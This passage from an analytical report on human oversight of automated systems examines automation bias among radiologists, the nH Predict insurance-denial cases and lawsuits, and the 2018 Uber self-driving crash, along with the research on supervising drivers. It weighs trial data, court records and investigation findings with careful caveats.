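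The state's programme has expanded faster than Doctronic's pilot. In October 2026, Nolla's system began to assess photographs of patients' skin and issue first-time prescriptions for acne, which involves diagnosis as well as renewal. Physicians review the first 100 patients beforehand and the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, then at least 10 per cent each month. If none of the first 100 is harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm is still 3 per cent. This smaller number of advance reviews is easier to defend than it would be for blood thinners, because Nolla may prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Utah has also approved August AI's system for renewing medicines for long-term illnesses and Expect Fitness's system for providing pelvic-floor therapy. Both companies need written permission from regulators before they reduce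 human review.

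## Doctors who sign off machine output: medical images and insurance claims

Utah plans to withdraw physicians from prescription renewals in stages, but in most medical uses of AI, a qualified person still formally decides every case. Software marks a scan or predicts a patient's recovery, and a doctor signs off. This protects patients only if the doctor notices wrong outputs and is free to act on them. Experiments in radiology have measured how often doctors notice such errors, and a US lawsuit over nursing-home coverage concerns whether doctors made the decisions at all.

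### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact made up the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly:

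| Readers | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misgraded more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias. It does not show how often the bias causes mistakes in a clinic, because no patient's treatment depended on the readings and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than products in clinical use produce. The middle column covers readings made with the right answer on the screen, so it does not measure unaided reading.

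*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without software that marks possible aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. On scans where the software had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23 per cent when they saw the mark. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study cannot show that experts are unaffected by the software's marks.

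Software can also mislead by marking nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers detected (their sensitivity) fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with such errors, so these percentages are also a poor guide to ordinary practice.

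Doctors may be bad at resisting wrong advice from any source. In another experiment, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases.

A recent randomised trial shows that completing a course on AI is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model when they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

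### How many errors remain after review

A reviewer corrects some of a machine's errors, misses others and sometimes changes an output that was right. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *m* the share of its errors that the reviewer misses, and *s* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

E = e × m + (1 − e) × s.

Suppose an attentive reviewer misses 20 per cent of the machine's errors and spoils 1 per cent of its correct outputs. An inattentive reviewer accepts almost everything, and so misses 80 per cent of the errors but spoils only 0.2 per cent of the correct outputs. For 1,000 cases, with invented numbers throughout, the results are:

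| Reviewer | Errors left if the machine makes 50 | Errors left if the machine makes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 |
| Attentive | 50 × 0.2 + 950 × 0.01 = 19.5 | 5 × 0.2 + 995 × 0.01 = 11.0 |
| Inattentive | 50 × 0.8 + 950 × 0.002 = 41.9 | 5 × 0.8 + 995 × 0.002 = 6.0 |

With the weaker machine, the attentive reviewer removes about three-fifths of the errors and the inattentive one about a sixth. With the better machine, both reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, and the attentive reviewer adds more because she changes more. Review reduces the total only when it corrects more errors than it introduces, or when e(1 − m) > (1 − e)s. For the attentive reviewer, this happens only if the machine is wrong in more than about 1.2 per cent of cases.

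The formula gives all errors equal weight, which hospitals should not do. If the machine's five errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's ten are unnecessary follow-up appointments, the hospital has good reason to keep her. Hospitals should calculate the result separately for each kind of error.

In Dratsch's study, the machine was wrong in 30 per cent of the 40 test cases. For inexperienced readers, the formula gives an error rate after review of 0.3 × 0.802 + 0.7 × 0.203, or about 38 per cent. The rate is 36 per cent for the middle group and 29 per cent for the most experienced. Accepting every suggestion without looking at the images would have given an error rate of 30 per cent, so even with a machine this poor, only the most experienced group improved on it, and only slightly. However, many of these errors may have been small differences of grade rather than missed cancers.

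*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments run between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23), and the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero. Combinations did better in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI and in tasks that involved creating content, according to MIT Sloan, Malone's business school.

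The baseline for this finding was the better of the two, which is much harder to beat than the person alone. The finding therefore doesn't show that people do worse with AI than without it, as popular accounts sometimes claim. A trial by Goh and colleagues shows the difference. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, and the median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without, a gap well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Access to GPT-4 did not measurably harm the physicians' performance, but they gained almost none of its advantage. A person who knows less than the machine has trouble telling its errors from its correct answers, so in the formula, attempts to reduce *m* tend to raise *s*.

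### Why screening with AI did better

The largest trial of AI in breast screening, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), gave a much better result. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas.

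With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. These figures do not show whether radiologists had begun to overlook cancers that the software missed, so Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) examined interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sánchez gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI support was no worse by the trial's standard but not demonstrably better. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per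 cent in both groups.

An interval cancer is discovered whether or not the radiologist agreed with the software, so MASAI's evidence is much stronger than the agreement rates in Utah, where the physician's verdict was the standard. But MASAI tested only one AI system in one country, and it did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient) or deaths from breast cancer.

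MASAI does not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, because it compared AI support with ordinary practice and never tested the software alone. Its contrast with Dratsch's experiment is harder to explain, but Sánchez suggests that it depends on what the software shows. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, whereas checking a suggested grade or diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the aneurysm study counts somewhat against it, since marks alone misled inexperienced readers.

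The error rate probably matters at least as much. A reader who follows the software too readily does little damage if the software is seldom wrong, but the suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong 30 per cent of the time. In MASAI, the software also had bounded autonomy over the allocation of work. It could withdraw the second radiologist without anyone's approval, but it could not clear a woman by itself, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The interval cancers provide an outside check on whether these bounds were safe.

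### Loss of skill

Colonoscopy provides the best evidence that AI assistance helps, as well as the best-known warning about its after-effects. Doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, software that marks possible growths on the video raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) notes that studies of everyday practice have since cast doubt on the size of the benefit.

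Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, examined how doctors perform without the same kind of software after it has been introduced. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI into routine work, and counted only colonoscopies done without it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

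The most likely alternative explanation is that the patients examined before and after the change differed. Doctors did not assign them to the two periods at random, and once a centre has AI, the patients it examines without AI may be a different group. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured and still found lower odds of detection after exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69), but they could not adjust for unmeasured differences. Three months is also too short to distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary lapse in concentration, like the one drivers can have when a car steers itself.

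If the decline is real, switching off faulty software, a common safe state, becomes less safe, because the hospital then relies on doctors who may detect less than they did before the software arrived. *m* would also change over time. If the attentive reviewer in the example above gradually came to miss 35 per cent of the weaker machine's errors instead of 20, the errors left in 1,000 cases would rise from 19.5 to 27 with no change in the machine. Hospitals could detect this only by measuring doctors' unaided performance at intervals.

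Even an alert doctor cannot see some failures, because they appear only across many patients. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before it had been independently evaluated. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Each clinician had seen a few alerts, some right and some wrong, and had no way to work out how often the model was wrong overall.

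### A nursing-home stay that ended on day 17

Insurers also use predictions about patients, and the person who signs off works for the company that pays for the care. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Many Medicare Advantage insurers hire a contractor, naviHealth, to manage care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of 6 million earlier patients. It estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home and gives a target discharge date.

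Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT followed individual decisions in a 2023 series, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. One concerned Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, was a naviHealth client. The events took place in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

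nH Predict estimated that Walter would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. The medical notes from that month described pain at the top of the scale and a patient who could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director stated that she had recovered enough to fall outside Medicare's coverage criteria, and cited the 16.6-day estimate. On day 17, the insurer stopped paying. Walter appealed, and more than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed payment for over three weeks of treatment. By then, she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

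A physician was in the loop, in that a medical director gave an opinion before the payment stopped. But the stay ended almost exactly when the algorithm had predicted, despite the evidence in the notes. The case would fail the tracking condition described earlier, which requires a decision to change when the relevant facts change.

Later reviewers do not always correct such a decision. Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member, broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. The notice ending her coverage arrived shortly after those 15 days, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, when staff still needed a hoist to move her. The insurer rejected her first appeal. An outside review organisation, Livanta, rejected the second, finding no medical issue that required daily skilled nursing. She went home with a bill of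 almost $40,000, and in late November a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full.

Reporters and lawyers choose cases like these because something went wrong, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often that happens. But they show that a right of appeal can fail the time condition, because a patient who cannot pay the bills in the meantime may have to leave care before she has recovered, even if a court later refunds the money.

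### A target of 1 per cent

Radiologists in an experiment can overrule the software without penalty, but NaviHealth's staff were under pressure to follow an algorithm's projections of how long patients would stay. The company told case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the projected number of days, and later tightened the target to 1 per cent, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Employees who did not keep close to the projections risked dismissal, according to the STAT reporters' own account, Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

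The target applied to stays overall, so a case manager could let one patient stay longer if others left early, but there was little room for this. Sixty patients with a projected stay of 16.6 days each total 996 days, and 1 per cent of that is about 10 days. One patient who needed three more weeks, as Walter did, would use about twice the allowance for all sixty.

A target of this kind raises *m* even when the reviewers are attentive, because a case manager can see that an estimate is wrong and still have a reason to let it stand. The target also makes agreement between staff and algorithm useless as evidence of accuracy, because the company has made agreement a condition of the job.

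### Did physicians decide?

UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not decide anything. NaviHealth told STAT that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. A spokesman told KFF Health News that the predicted stays "are estimates only", but its article *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* also found that naviHealth's website promised health plans significant savings from the technology.

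A lawsuit filed in November 2023, now before a federal court in Minnesota, accuses UnitedHealthcare of using the algorithm in place of doctors. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

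The judge held that federal law displaces several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but he let their contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the question is whether the company kept that promise. Even if a medical director signed every denial, the plaintiffs could still argue that a doctor who signs what the algorithm has already determined has not made a decision.

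The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, what it was meant to achieve and whether its designers intended it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also hand over records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, and of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its medical directors and care coordinators from November 2017 onwards. It does not have to provide the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the tool.

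nH Predict's code could show how it arrives at 16.6 days, but the staff records are probably more useful for assessing human control, because only they can show what happened to people who disagreed with the tool.

No court has yet ruled on whether the algorithm made the decisions. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs also say that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the claims review they had been promised. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator,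 but the plaintiffs object that it raised this defence too late.

Cigna, another large insurer, faces a similar suit from patients over a system called PxDx. The patients allege that Cigna's doctors used it to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, the time records alone would show that nobody read the files. On 30 October 2026, the patients asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

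### What appeals reveal, and what the rules require

The Lokken complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. News reports and social media posts often cite the first figure as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only appealed denials. For every 10,000 denials, the alleged rates would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 9,980, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Patients with the strongest cases are also the most likely to appeal, so the reversal rate may not apply to the other denials.

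The inspector general of the US health department has better data on a related decision, whether to admit patients to nursing homes. Across 19 insurers, patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of denials of admission requests in June 2024 and won 95 per cent of those appeals, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). At least 17 per cent of all denials were therefore overturned (0.18 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17). NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's denials that were appealed. These figures cover admission, so they do not measure the accuracy of nH Predict's estimates of how long patients should stay. They do suggest that naviHealth's first reviews were poor, whether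 or not an algorithm was involved.

The Minnesota court also cites *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In the court's summary, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the algorithm nH Predict in 2019. Because the insurer introduced both together, the increase does not measure the algorithm's effect alone.

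Since January 2024, federal rules have restricted how Medicare Advantage insurers may use algorithms in coverage decisions. As proposed in December 2022, the rules would stop insurers from denying care based on clinical criteria "not found in traditional Medicare coverage policies". Insurers could still write their own criteria based on current, publicly available evidence. Each insurer would also need a committee to review the insurer's practices every year.

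A rule about criteria might not have helped Frances Walter, because the medical director in her case cited Medicare's criteria and used the algorithm's estimate as a reason to think she no longer met them. To find out whether a physician really decides, an inspector would need to know what the physician read, how long it took, and how often the company's physicians approve care beyond the predicted date. The inspector general has asked the agency that runs Medicare to collect data on every request, including which contractor handled it, and to address the failures in first reviews that lead to so many reversals. The agency has not said whether it agrees with the second recommendation.

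## Drivers who supervise automation: the 2018 Uber crash and after

Someone supervising an automated car may have two seconds to notice a danger, realise that the car will not deal with it, and brake, whereas a radiologist who doubts a machine's suggestion can look at the image again. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had the car's data and video of the employee's face, so its account shows in unusual detail how human supervision can fail.

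### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system that worked only on routes the company had mapped. At 9.58 p.m. the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

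| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately moving along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
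| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software used an object's label to help predict how it would move. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. The pedestrian's earlier positions would have shown that she was walking across the road, but the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. For four seconds, it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's path. Labeling her a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software did not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk was crossing. It could infer that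 she was crossing only by tracking her continuously as a pedestrian.

The car stayed within its operating limits. Uber allowed testing on mapped roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather, and the software would not start anywhere else. Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing between junctions. Uber knew about this hazard but set no limit to account for the fact that the software could not anticipate such crossings.

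### Why the car did not brake

When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this pause, called *action suppression*, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, although no alert told her to. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely. Its deceleration could not exceed 7 metres per second squared or increase by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If these limits made a collision unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

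Removing the pause alone would have achieved little. Under the second limit, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted strength, and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. Without either limit, braking at the 0.92 g that police measured on that road, the car needed about 21 metres to stop and had about 22. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so a collision was still likely, but at a much lower speed. Uber later abolished the pause and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up.

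The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, both able to recognise pedestrians. They switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own systems active. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brake engaged at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

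Volvo ran this simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard XC90 also avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In this report's terms, Uber had disabled a runtime monitor and relied on the operator instead. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority, and kept the Volvo functions on.

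### The operator's time to react

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The time condition requires that the driver can notice the danger, understand it and act, and that the car can respond, before harm occurs. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped the car by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection. A driver who noticed Herzberg only after the car came out of a bend would have had 1.9 seconds. An attentive driver would therefore have had about two to four seconds to see her and start to respond, but the operator spent most of that time looking down.

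The same figures reveal a fault in the design, which depended on the operator seeing the danger before the software alerted her. The NTSB estimated that full braking had to begin about two seconds before impact. That estimate is cautious, because a car covers less ground while braking than at a steady speed, and the rough calculation above puts the last possible moment at about 1.2 seconds. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late by either measure. An operator who waited for it could not have saved Herzberg, however fast she reacted.

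Uber could check whether its operators were watching the road, but seldom did. A camera recorded the operator's face that night, and she looked down for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg one lap later. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Spot checks usually followed a report of misconduct. Through these checks, Uber caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

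Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people. Having a second person in the car also made it harder for the driver to watch television unnoticed. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds.

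### Why watching is hard

Psychologists had predicted this kind of failure long before automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) studied factories and power stations where people watched over automatic controls. She observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do the parts that are too hard to automate. This includes taking over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. Yet operators lose that skill because the machine does the routine work, and they know little about the current state of the process because they have not been controlling it.

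Bainbridge drew on wartime and post-war research on *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for rare events. This research had shown that even highly motivated people cannot sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that alarms rather than people should detect unlikely faults. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, "whatever the investment needed". She argued that nobody should build the process if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

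The half-hour limit does not fit the Tempe crash well, even though the operator had been on public roads for 39 minutes. Her phone began streaming at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before she reached those roads, so she had already decided to divide her attention and did not lose it gradually during the drive. The NTSB considers such distraction typical of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. That explanation is plausible for someone who had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, but she would have developed this complacency over months, and a rest break every half hour would not have prevented it.

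### The Volvo experiments

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) tested whether putting the phone away and watching the road is enough to keep a driver safe, using 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. Each followed another vehicle for 30 minutes in a car that steered itself with high but not perfect reliability. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag, about three seconds ahead.

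In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise the car, with no reminders if they looked away. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six steered around it. The car braked by itself for the others, so nobody crashed.

In the second experiment, the car did not brake for the rubbish bag. The 16 drivers read a two-page manual that explained the car's limitations and made them responsible for safety. A message appeared if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds at once, or for most of a 12-second period. If they ignored it, the car slowed slightly. About halfway through the drive, the researchers made the car drift into the next lane, and six drivers did not steer it back. This time, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, but five of the 16 drove into the bag. All five had their eyes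 on the road throughout the five seconds before they hit it.

In the third experiment, 60 drivers received explicit training, about a week beforehand, on the situations that the car could not handle. Half of them also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Across the last two experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Subtracting the earlier five crashes leaves 16 of 60 (27 per cent) in the third experiment, so the fuller training made little visible difference.

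The drivers' explanations point to understanding, the second term in the time condition. One had been about to steer but expected the car to do it. In the second experiment, those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 for the rest. The drivers who crashed saw the bag in time but realised too late, or not at all, that they had to act.

With 76 drivers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about 19 to 39 per cent. The rate may also be different on public roads, because the participants worked for the manufacturer, had two experimenters in the car, and knew they were on a test track. Some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. But the result still disproves the assumption that a driver who is watching and knows the rules will always intervene.

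Other experiments suggest that time is short even for drivers who do react. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulated car reached its steering limit in a bend, and none of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane. They first had to get their hands back on the wheel, and their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) examined steering faults that occurred without warning. Reaction times depended on how severe the fault was and how much else the driver had to think about, and the paper's model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

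### Measuring attention

Driver monitoring tries to measure whether someone is watching, rather than assume it. A camera can estimate where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are closed. A steering sensor registers either touch or *torque*, the turning force of a hand on the wheel. If the signal disappears for too long, the car typically shows a message, then adds a sound, and may finally slow down or stop assisting.

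Each sensor measures only a proxy for attention. A torque sensor can miss a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it. Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained that the system gave warnings and switched off while their hands were on the wheel. A torque sensor can also treat a driver as attentive who is holding the wheel but watching a film, which is the more dangerous error. Cameras are better at detecting that kind of distraction, but a camera would have classed the Volvo drivers who crashed as attentive.

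The threshold matters too. If Uber's car had used the Volvo study's 3.4-second limit on single glances, the operator's last look down would have triggered a reminder about 2.6 seconds before impact. By the NTSB's estimate, this would have left her half a second to look up, understand and brake. A two-second limit would have given her about 1.9 seconds, but it would also have produced many more warnings. The main benefit would have come earlier in the trip. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, and seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, so repeated alarms might have made her put the phone away or prompted a supervisor to end the drive.

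Monitoring might also look for signs of misplaced trust. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) analysed how 54 drivers in the Volvo experiments behaved earlier in the drive to predict who would crash, and found three telling patterns. A prediction fitted to drivers on one test track needs to be tested on others before a manufacturer can rely on it.

### Tesla and the regulators

Evidence that monitoring improves where drivers look is much stronger than evidence that it prevents crashes. The closest thing to a large field test is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and keeps its distance from other traffic but requires the driver to supervise. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's warnings through a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, closed its main investigation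 in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and concluded that Autopilot's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for how freely they could use it. At least 13 fatal crashes involved foreseeable misuse by drivers.

The regulator immediately opened a second inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had also crashed. Those crashes show that stronger warnings do not prevent every accident, but determining whether the warnings reduced the crash rate would require knowing the distance driven with Autopilot before and after the update, on comparable roads. In October 2025, the agency began investigating whether Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in about 2.9 million cars, has a defect, after reports that it had run red lights and entered the wrong lanes.

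Tesla maintains that both products require a fully attentive driver and make driving safer. It publishes figures showing far fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than the US average. The comparison is weak because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent for all cars, and because Teslas are newer than the average car.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Tesla replied that no customer had complained. The Volvo results make the names relevant to safety as well as consumer law, because the drivers who crashed were those who expected the most from the car.

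### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she argued that the human in a complex automated system may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails, whether or not the designers intend this.

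The criminal cases after the Tempe crash seem at first to fit her description closely. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The operator had not chosen the one-second pause, switched off the Volvo's emergency brake or removed the second operator.

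Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also listed the state's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors.

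The strongest reply to Elish is that the operator had accepted a known duty. Watching the road was her paid job, and she had completed at least three weeks of training for it. Uber banned phones at the wheel, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch television. She could have met this duty by leaving the phone in her bag, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. Excusing her entirely would also remove a reason for other drivers to pay attention.

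That reply justifies holding her responsible for using the phone, but not treating her as the only safeguard, because Uber could foresee that some of its 254 operators in Tempe would stop watching and had already caught 18 doing so. The duty argument is weaker still for the Volvo drivers who crashed while watching the road as instructed. They had accepted the same duty, but after half an hour in a highly reliable car, many expected it to act. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* argues that judgements of guilt should take into account what a supervising driver is able to do.

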